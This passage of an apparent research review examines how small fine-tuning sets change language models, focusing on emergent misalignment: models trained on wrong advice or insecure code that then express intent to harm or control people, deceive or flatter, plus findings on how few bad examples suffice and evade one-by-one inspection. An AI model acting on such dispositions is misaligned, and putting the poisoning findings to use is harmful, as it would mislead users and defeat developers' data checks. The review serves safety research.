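|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In all three cases, the model fits every label exactly. With random signs, the typical effect on new prompts peaks at about 0.05, near 100 examples, then shrinks as the dataset grows. With consistent labels, 500 examples move an unrelated prompt 83% as far as they move the training prompts.

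The minimum-norm rule produces this difference because each prompt's feature list has a small part that all prompts share and a large part of its own. Fitting one label through the shared part takes a weight of 10, with a squared size of 100, while fitting it through the prompt's own part takes weights with a squared size of only about 1. Training on a single example therefore changes little else. But the same weight of 10 on the shared part would fit 500 labels of +1 at once, while fitting them separately would take weights with a total squared size of about 505. The minimum-norm solution then relies mostly on the shared part, which also affects every new prompt.

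Removing any one example would hardly affect the shift. According to the formula for adding one example, the 500th consistent example changes the model's output on a new prompt by only about 0.0003. Someone who checks the examples one at a time could therefore find nothing unusual in a dataset that greatly changes the model's disposition.

Regularization gives little protection against the shift from consistent examples. A ridge penalty equal to each prompt's similarity to itself reduces the shift caused by 500 such examples from 0.83 to 0.72. Early stopping also blocks noise better than it blocks a consistent pattern. Gradient descent learns what the examples share about six times as fast as it learns their differences, so when it has learned 95% of the shared part, it has learned only 39% of the differences.

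Benign overfitting thus protects against noise that cancels out, but not against consistent examples. Even when the labels are consistent, their effects can cancel if the similarities differ in sign. If similarities are about 0.01 in size but randomly positive or negative, 500 consistent labels typically move the output on a new prompt by about 0.2, up for some prompts and down for others, so the model acquires no general tendency. The weak directions in the benign overfitting theorem behave this way. A broad change in disposition requires similarities that mostly have the same sign.

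### Which premises remain untested

The 1% figure is an assumption, and real similarities probably vary. In the example, the kernel of 32 prompts has a condition number of 1.3. For 32 training prompts from a single task, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured condition numbers from about 10 to nearly 12,000, so some directions counted far more than others. These figures do not measure how similar a prompt about code is to one about medicine, or whether such similarities mostly have the same sign. Researchers have measured directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, but a shared direction in that activity does not establish how similar the gradients are.

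The linear approximation may not hold for the models of most interest. Malladi et al. and Rahimi Afzal et al. tested it on small models that classify text, using new examples of the same task. A large model that writes long answers may learn new features during fine-tuning, which would change the similarities between examples as it trains.

Language models are also trained differently from the model in the example. Developers usually minimize the negative log-probability of each token, which never reaches zero, and stop after a few passes over the data, so the fit may not be exact. They commonly use Adam, which doesn't necessarily find the minimum-norm change. Early in training, Adam roughly uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which gives a different kernel. Malladi and colleagues cite a result that no kernel describes Adam's later behavior when each step uses many examples.

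Finally, the example predicts a score, while experimenters count how many sampled answers show a disposition. The score could move halfway without changing any answers, and a small further shift could then change many of them.

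## What small fine-tuning sets have been shown to change

A few hundred training examples, and sometimes a single one, can change how a language model behaves across a wide range of prompts. The clearest cases are improvements that mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Experiments on harmful changes have usually used thousands of examples, although in one, about 300 worked as well as 5,900.

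### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants from 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The two datasets differed in quality as well as size, so Zhou and colleagues varied each factor separately in a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not make its answers more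 helpful, according to grades from ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by 0.5 points on a six-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. A small dataset would then be enough, because it only has to select something the model can already do. This fits the linear example in which 500 consistent labels shifted the score on every prompt. LIMA's training answers differed in content but shared a style, so they all reinforced that style.

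Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the original 1,000 examples, which had none, raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The dataset also included 13 examples of declining a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a model trained without those 13 examples, so the effect of the examples is unclear.

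Test loss was a poor guide to these changes. As training continued, LIMA became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT rated the answers LIMA wrote more highly. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose when to stop training by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

The LIMA experiment is better evidence about style than about knowledge, since it measured which answers people prefer. LIMA lost more than half of its comparisons with GPT-4, which could be due to either weaker pretraining or too little later training. The hypothesis also does not specify what counts as style. Declining a dangerous request is partly a matter of format, but it is also a disposition that matters for safety. If training on 1,000 examples can bring out a helpful manner that a model learned in pretraining, training on a similar number could presumably bring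 out a harmful one.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single math problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Training on the best problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 math problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The average over six math tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the larger set.

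The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Of the 14 problems with individually reported results, training on any of 12 raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one too hard for the model, almost never produced a reward and led to smaller gains. All these scores come from the best checkpoint in each training run, chosen by its performance on the test problems themselves, so they are somewhat inflated.

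Training on one problem can also involve a lot of training. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to the same problem and received a grade for each. It solved the problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its accuracy on other problems kept improving long after that. It overfitted only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers. By then, its working on the training problem mixed correct steps with gibberish in several languages. As in benign overfitting, the strange behavior stayed close to the training input, and the model still answered new problems normally, getting about 74% right on MATH500.

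The model may have had little to learn from the problem it was trained on. The problem Wang and colleagues studied most closely was about wind pressure on a sail and had a labeled answer of 12.8. Before this training, the model already gave 12.7, which is more accurate, in 58% of its attempts. They ran several controls to find out what the training did.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 accuracy |
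|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| No training, but the prompt includes the solved sail problem | 59.0% |
| Training that only encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| Reward for any final answer in a readable format | 65.4% |
| Reward for the answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for the answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Reward for the answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for the answer 12.8 | 72.8–74.8% in different comparisons |

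Rewarding the format alone produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain over six tests. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and about 40% of its answers ended in repetition. Better use of the box does not account for all of the gain, because the untrained model often failed to reach the right answer. It scored only 36% even when another model graded its answers and ignored the box.

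Training with the correct label improved the model more than a reward for format alone. The untrained model sometimes gave the wrong answer 4, so training with 4 as the label could reinforce that mistake, and the result was worse than with the format reward. When the label was 929725, the model never learned to give that answer, so most of the improvement in that run probably came from the bonus for varied output, which every run with a reward in the table included.

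The gains also depended on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised the average over six tests only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues had warned that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the method beyond mathematics. They had other models write a problem combining biology, chemistry and physics, which asks how many photons it takes to break the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Training Qwen2.5-7B on it for 140 steps raised the model's average score across eight groups of subjects from 6.4 to 30.8. Training on 1,389 selected math problems instead raised it to 25.0, and training on the much larger MATH set raised it to 19.5. The single problem did about as well as the 1,389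 on mathematics, and its advantage was in other subjects.

Here too, much of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. Adding one solved prealgebra problem to the prompt, with no training, raised the model's biology score from 5.1 to 40.3. A prealgebra problem contains no biology, so the model must have known the answers but failed to produce them in a usable form. When Li and colleagues put the DNA problem in the prompt instead, the average rose only to 7.7, so most of that problem's effect came from training.

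The labeled answer to the DNA problem, two photons, is also slightly wrong. Breaking the fragment's 30 bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, and two photons per molecule supply only about 598.5. As with the sail problem, the model improved across many subjects while earning rewards for an inexact answer.

Such training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, so one problem cannot teach a model mathematics or biology. But a tiny dataset can still change behavior broadly, because changing which abilities a model uses affects its answers to thousands of questions unrelated to the training problem.

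### Bad advice in one domain, bad behavior in others

Emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from narrow training data to unrelated prompts, is a broadly similar change. Domingues and colleagues count a response as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training domain, which excludes a model trained on insecure code that answers a question about dinner with insecure code.

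In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how general the effect is. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They also produced secure and insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and asked each resulting model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

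Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. Each pair of sets shared the same questions, so the wrong answers must have caused the difference. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, perhaps partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so training on wrong answers does more than remove safety training.

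Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, in four of the domains with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the training answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the trained model might have picked up more from them than the errors. A grader supplies only a score, so o3-mini had to find the harmful behavior itself. It became broadly misaligned in many of these runs, and more so when it had no safety training. To limit the influence of general damage to the model, Wang and colleagues tested the latest checkpoint of each run at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent.

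Wang and colleagues also mixed wrong and right answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75% (4,500 examples). They had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Higher activity may provide an early warning, but it does not by itself show that the model would misbehave.

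More realistic data produced weaker effects. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, though it became more deceptive in other tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the model also became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

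### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Most studies report emergent misalignment as the share of answers that a judge model marks as misaligned. That share depends on the questions, the judge, the judge's cutoff and how incoherent answers are treated. Many studies use about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten. The most common set is the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. Questions chosen because they bring out the effect can show that it exists, but they exaggerate how common it is.

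Even the wider set of 44 questions is closer to some training datasets than to others. More than a third of the questions concern an emergency or another risk, such as a child who has swallowed a battery, so they are barely out-of-domain for a model fine-tuned on wrong health advice. Questions about political beliefs or a dream dinner party are a better test of whether the model's behavior has changed broadly.

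Incoherent answers can raise or lower the measured rate of misalignment. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers make no sense and 12 are coherent and misaligned. The rate is 12% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. Wang and colleagues sampled again whenever an answer was incoherent, and Domingues and colleagues dropped such answers, so both report something closer to the rate among coherent answers. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, coherence fell in all eight models, by an average of 27 percentage points in the worst case.

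They built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, to address these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and it removes items from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. Two judges score each answer against a definition of the specific behavior. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterward, the shift is

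(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 60% to 72% is a shift of 0.3, because the rate rose by 12 of a possible 40 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared the resulting shifts in behavior with the rate on the eight standard questions. The rate was a good guide to the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the two models' shifts typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they were furthest apart, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce.

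A rate of zero on the standard questions could also hide changes in behavior. The insecure code dataset scored 0.00 on these questions, averaged over the eight models, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored 0.00, while deception shifted by 0.31. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so the 0.31 shift represents a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points.

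The effect in EMERGE also varied between models, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8's shift may have been near zero because LoRA left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and found no clear link between the size of the shift and the size of the model, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that larger models changed more.

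Whether a fine-tuned model misbehaves can also depend on the context of the question. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of their answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions after a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) about coding, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%. Thresholds such as the 75% Wang and colleagues found for code therefore apply only to the settings tested. A mixture that seems safe may still produce a model that misbehaves when the prompt resembles its training data.

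Two critiques go further. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that reformatting the training prompts, without changing their content, can greatly change how misaligned a model becomes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment, but the result was so sensitive to minor properties of the data that part of the reported effect may come from the datasets and the tests. Some of this criticism is addressed by OpenAI's matched controls, in which the same questions with correct answers caused no misalignment. This shows that wrong answers can have a broad effect, but the size of that effect may still depend heavily on format.

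### Some bad examples matter more than others

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether all bad examples contribute equally, so that removing any fifth of them would have the same effect. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to the 44 questions were misaligned.

They estimated the influence of each example from gradients. Let φ measure misaligned behavior, let ℓ be the loss on one training example, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Then

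influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ

This score approximates how fast φ would change if the example were given slightly more weight in training. A simpler score that compares only the directions of the two gradients worked nearly as well. Both scores are closely related to the neural tangent kernel.

Paulo and colleagues then removed 20% of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each choice. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential ones lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55%. So gradients gave useful predictions about a model that writes full answers. Earlier tests of the linear approximation had covered small text classifiers.

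These effects are also larger than the earlier linear example would predict. In that example, any two prompts had a similarity of 0.01, so removing any fifth of 5,900 consistent examples would change the shift by less than half a percentage point. Real examples must therefore differ in how strongly they affect other prompts, and some weaken the effect of the rest. Even so, a model trained only on the least influential examples became misaligned.

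It is hard to tell which examples are influential by reading them. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, could separate good advice from bad almost perfectly, but removing the advice it rated most harmful barely changed the misalignment rate. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be clearly wrong and overconfident. Influence also depended on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. Filtering data using one model may therefore leave in the examples that most influence another.

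### How few bad examples are enough

Paulo and colleagues also provide the best evidence on small harmful datasets. OLMo became slightly more misaligned when they fine-tuned it on a random 5% of the bad career advice, about 295 examples, than when they used all 5,900. The choice of examples made a large difference at this size, with one selection of 5% leading to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another to only 20%.

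A single pass over 1% of the data, about 59 examples, had little effect. That may reflect too little training more than too few examples. The model processed 16 examples at a time, so 59 examples provide only four updates, while 295 provide about 18. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the 59 most influential examples, each repeated about a hundred times, produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset had caused. This was the smallest dataset in these experiments that caused the effect. The 59 least influential examples barely raised misalignment.

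A dataset may have a weak effect outside its domain partly because the model has not fully learned it, which complicates such comparisons. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment outside the training domain usually rises as the training loss falls. The models that Paulo and colleagues trained on the least influential 20% of examples also gave bad advice less often inside the domain, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

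Smaller datasets can change a single behavior without making a model broadly misaligned. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues did this with training sets of 150 examples. But most demonstrations of emergent misalignment use thousands of examples. Betley and colleagues and the OpenAI team used 6,000 per dataset, and Domingues and colleagues accepted only datasets with at least 4,000, to make it less likely that a weak result was due to a lack of data.

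The 295 examples that changed OLMo were also all bad. In the OpenAI mixtures, 300 bad health answers among 5,700 good ones produced no misaligned answers to the test questions. The two experiments used different models and advice, but the contrast suggests that a few hundred bad examples have much less effect when good examples of the same kind greatly outnumber them.

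## Why narrow training data produces broad changes

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can change its answers about many others because it strengthens something the model uses across many prompts. Researchers disagree about what that is. Some describe it as a reckless or malicious character that the model learned in pretraining, some as the solution that training finds most easily, and some as ordinary generalization to similar prompts. These accounts are mostly compatible, except in their strongest versions.

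### Characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and a model predicts it better if it tracks who is speaking. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens personas that would plausibly give such advice. This lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the personas' other habits on other subjects.

They looked for these personas in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that split the activity of a middle layer into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the 44 test questions rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Then they steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the layer's activity as the model wrote. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10% or less.

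The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, was linked to morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Many of the other nine features involved sarcasm or fiction.

Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce errors. Training on obviously wrong answers increased the activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly wrong ones increased the activation of a feature for understatement. Fine-tuning thus seems to strengthen a mixture of tendencies that depends on the data.

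Steering shows that a feature can cause misaligned answers, but fine-tuning might still work in some other way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this with directions found before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Any differences in the model's activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120. The sets for any two subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets.

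Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the model's activity at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added the same directions to the original model's activity as it answered.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
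| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | Up to 45.4%, rising with strength |
| No fine-tuning, a random direction added | None |

The drop to zero is less decisive than it looks. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the training domain, where its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to 0. Anything that prevents a model from learning the narrow lesson will also prevent that lesson from spreading. Random directions also probably carry much less of the model's normal activity, so removing them is a milder treatment than removing the persona directions.

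Adding the directions is better evidence because it involved no harmful training. It shows that the original model already contained directions that can produce broad misalignment. But they may not account for everything that fine-tuning does. When Nadaf removed them only while the fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. All these results come from one model. It had already been trained as an assistant, so the results don't show whether pretraining or later training created the directions.

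If narrow training changes a model broadly by changing its persona, data that clearly display a persona should have a stronger effect than data that are merely wrong. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Answers written in an evil character made the models clearly misaligned, while incorrect answers had almost no effect. The evil answers also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, so lost ability does not explain the result. But those answers were openly malicious, so the models' harmful behavior was closer to their training data. The finding that incorrect answers had almost no effect also conflicts with the OpenAI results.

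How a dataset presents its bad answers can also matter. Betley and colleagues found that most of the misalignment disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. On the persona account, the course provides a reason for writing such code that doesn't imply bad character.

Nadaf found only a weak version of this effect. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further toward misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two shared. A step of the same size on ordinary chat data moved it further than either. Much of the early movement therefore did not depend on the intent behind the data. After full training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, the reverse of what the persona account predicts.

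### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without changing in other ways. To make models learn this narrow solution, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without the penalty, the models learned a general solution and became misaligned on many subjects.

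The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. It reached a lower training loss for a weight change of a given size, and its loss rose less when the researchers perturbed that change. The direction of the change also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

Efficiency connects this result to the minimum-norm rule. In the earlier example of 500 consistent labels, the smallest weight change relied mostly on what the prompts shared. If the model already has a strong direction for "give harmful advice" but would need a new distinction to limit that advice to medicine, the general solution will usually need the smaller weight change. Stability may matter because each training step is noisy, and a solution that tolerates noise is easier to reach and keep.

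The update can be very simple. A rank-one LoRA update to a layer has the form

change in output = (a·x) × b

where x is the layer's input and a and b are two learned lists of numbers. The update always pushes the output in the same direction, b, and only the strength of the push, a·x, depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues needed no more than a rank-one change to a single weight matrix to produce emergent misalignment in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Mukherjee and colleagues cite a similar result for rank-one updates at a middle layer, the same place where steering causes the most misalignment. Later layers can turn one push into many kinds of harmful answer, so the update doesn't have to contain separate instructions for each subject.

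Changing the course of training does not easily lead to the narrow solution. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned on other subjects. On their largest sets of test questions, that run's alignment score was never more than about 4 points out of 100 higher than the other's.

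### A constant bias in unrelated text

If fine-tuning relies on something that all its examples share, the change should be visible even on text unrelated to them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such changes in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

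This average difference contained a readable trace of the training data. With a multiple of it added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about high-growth stocks. An AI agent that could see such traces identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that couldn't see them but could question each model 50 times identified it for 39%.

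Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias is a form of overfitting. All the examples concern one subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the bias with the original model's activity. This made all three small models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, while the third had changed too much for a clear test. The bias therefore helps on the training data and can hurt elsewhere, unlike the memorized labels in benign overfitting, which have little effect far from the training inputs.

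Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the bias. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts already weakened the trace substantially, and with 80,000, steering had almost no more effect than in an unbiased model. Training on ordinary text discourages a constant bias because the bias makes the model worse at predicting passages on other subjects. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. These experiments did not involve emergent misalignment, and training on mixed data can leave a model that misbehaves only in contexts resembling its harmful examples.

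### Generalization by similarity

A third explanation, which doesn't require a persona, is that fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts it already represented much like the training prompts, as the update formula for linear models predicts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests this idea in six models, using insecure code and three kinds of bad advice as training data.

The researchers collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activity at the last token of each prompt and compared it with the average activity on the training data:

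distance = 1 − cosine similarity(prompt activity, average training activity)

Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

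This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to lie closer to the training data, so openness may explain part of the correlation. For insecure code, openness and distance had no such relationship.

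Distance also failed to predict smaller differences. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but this change was almost uncorrelated with the change in distance. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Similarity in particular ways therefore matters more than how similar two prompts are overall.

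*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examines how fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity on a prompt. The more a test prompt's activity before fine-tuning overlapped with that of the training prompts, the more closely its change resembled theirs. This overlap explained about 84% of the variation in a middle layer but 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5% in either layer. These figures describe the model's internal activity, not how harmful its answers were.

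The similarity account also casts doubt on a single misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. Nadaf likewise found a similarity of 0.90 among the changes in three models, all trained on bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* confirms the pattern for advice but not for code. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code.

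The researchers then tried to repair one model using the misalignment direction from another. Without intervention, the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%. A defense built from one harmful dataset can therefore increase misalignment in a model trained on another.

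### Whether the accounts conflict

The three explanations mostly address different questions. Persona research tries to identify what harmful examples have in common, efficiency explains why training uses that shared feature, and distance from the training data indicates which prompts it affects most. For example, a model can already have a representation of reckless speakers, which training strengthens because that is an efficient way to fit the data. The effect can then appear mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

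The evidence conflicts with the claim that fine-tuning switches the model to one evil character. Such a switch should affect all subjects about equally and produce the same direction whatever the training data, and neither is true. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also compares fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. Distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.75 with harmfulness in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. That is evidence against a uniform switch, but not against a persona that is more active on some prompts than on others. The OpenAI results fit this weaker claim, since different datasets strengthened different mixtures of persona features.

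Similarity between prompts can't be the whole explanation either. Two datasets with the same questions are equally close to every test prompt, but only the one with incorrect answers causes broad misalignment. The content of the answers determines how behavior changes, and distance helps predict which prompts are affected. It would be useful to test whether prompts closer to the training data activate the persona features more strongly, and whether removing those features eliminates the correlation between distance and behavior change.

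Nadaf tried to distinguish between the explanations by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. If a model infers what kind of author it should imitate, bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount on one. Training on the mixture produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of misaligned answers, showed an extra effect from combining subjects. That effect reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probabilities of aligned answers, so the question remains open.

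### Predicting the spread from in-domain behavior

Whatever causes the spread, its size follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or on flattering answers. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the number of examples and other settings. For each pair of domains, they compared the share of answers that showed the behavior in-domain, p_in, with the share out-of-domain, p_out. The results lay close to a line of the form

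Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β describes how strongly the behavior spreads as the model learns it.

A simple model explains why such a line might appear. Suppose each answer has a normally distributed unsafety score and counts as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold. The probit of the unsafe share is the number of standard deviations by which the average score exceeds the threshold. If each increase of one standard deviation in the in-domain average comes with an increase of β standard deviations in the out-of-domain average, plotting the out-of-domain probit against the in-domain probit gives a line with slope β.

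When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) for each of 14 domain pairs. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were weaker, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. For example, when the training data encouraged dangerous sports and the test questions were medical, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. A developer should therefore check the line on a given model before relying on it.

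LoRA and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, barely changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope varied by at most 0.13 for any test domain. These methods could reduce how much unsafe behavior the model learned, but for a given amount of in-domain learning, about as much spread to other domains. For LoRA, this agrees with the kernel theory of fine-tuning.

Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time, the slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains. For example, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The table illustrates these two slopes, assuming an intercept of −0.5 for both lines.

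| Unsafe answers in-domain | Out-of-domain, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

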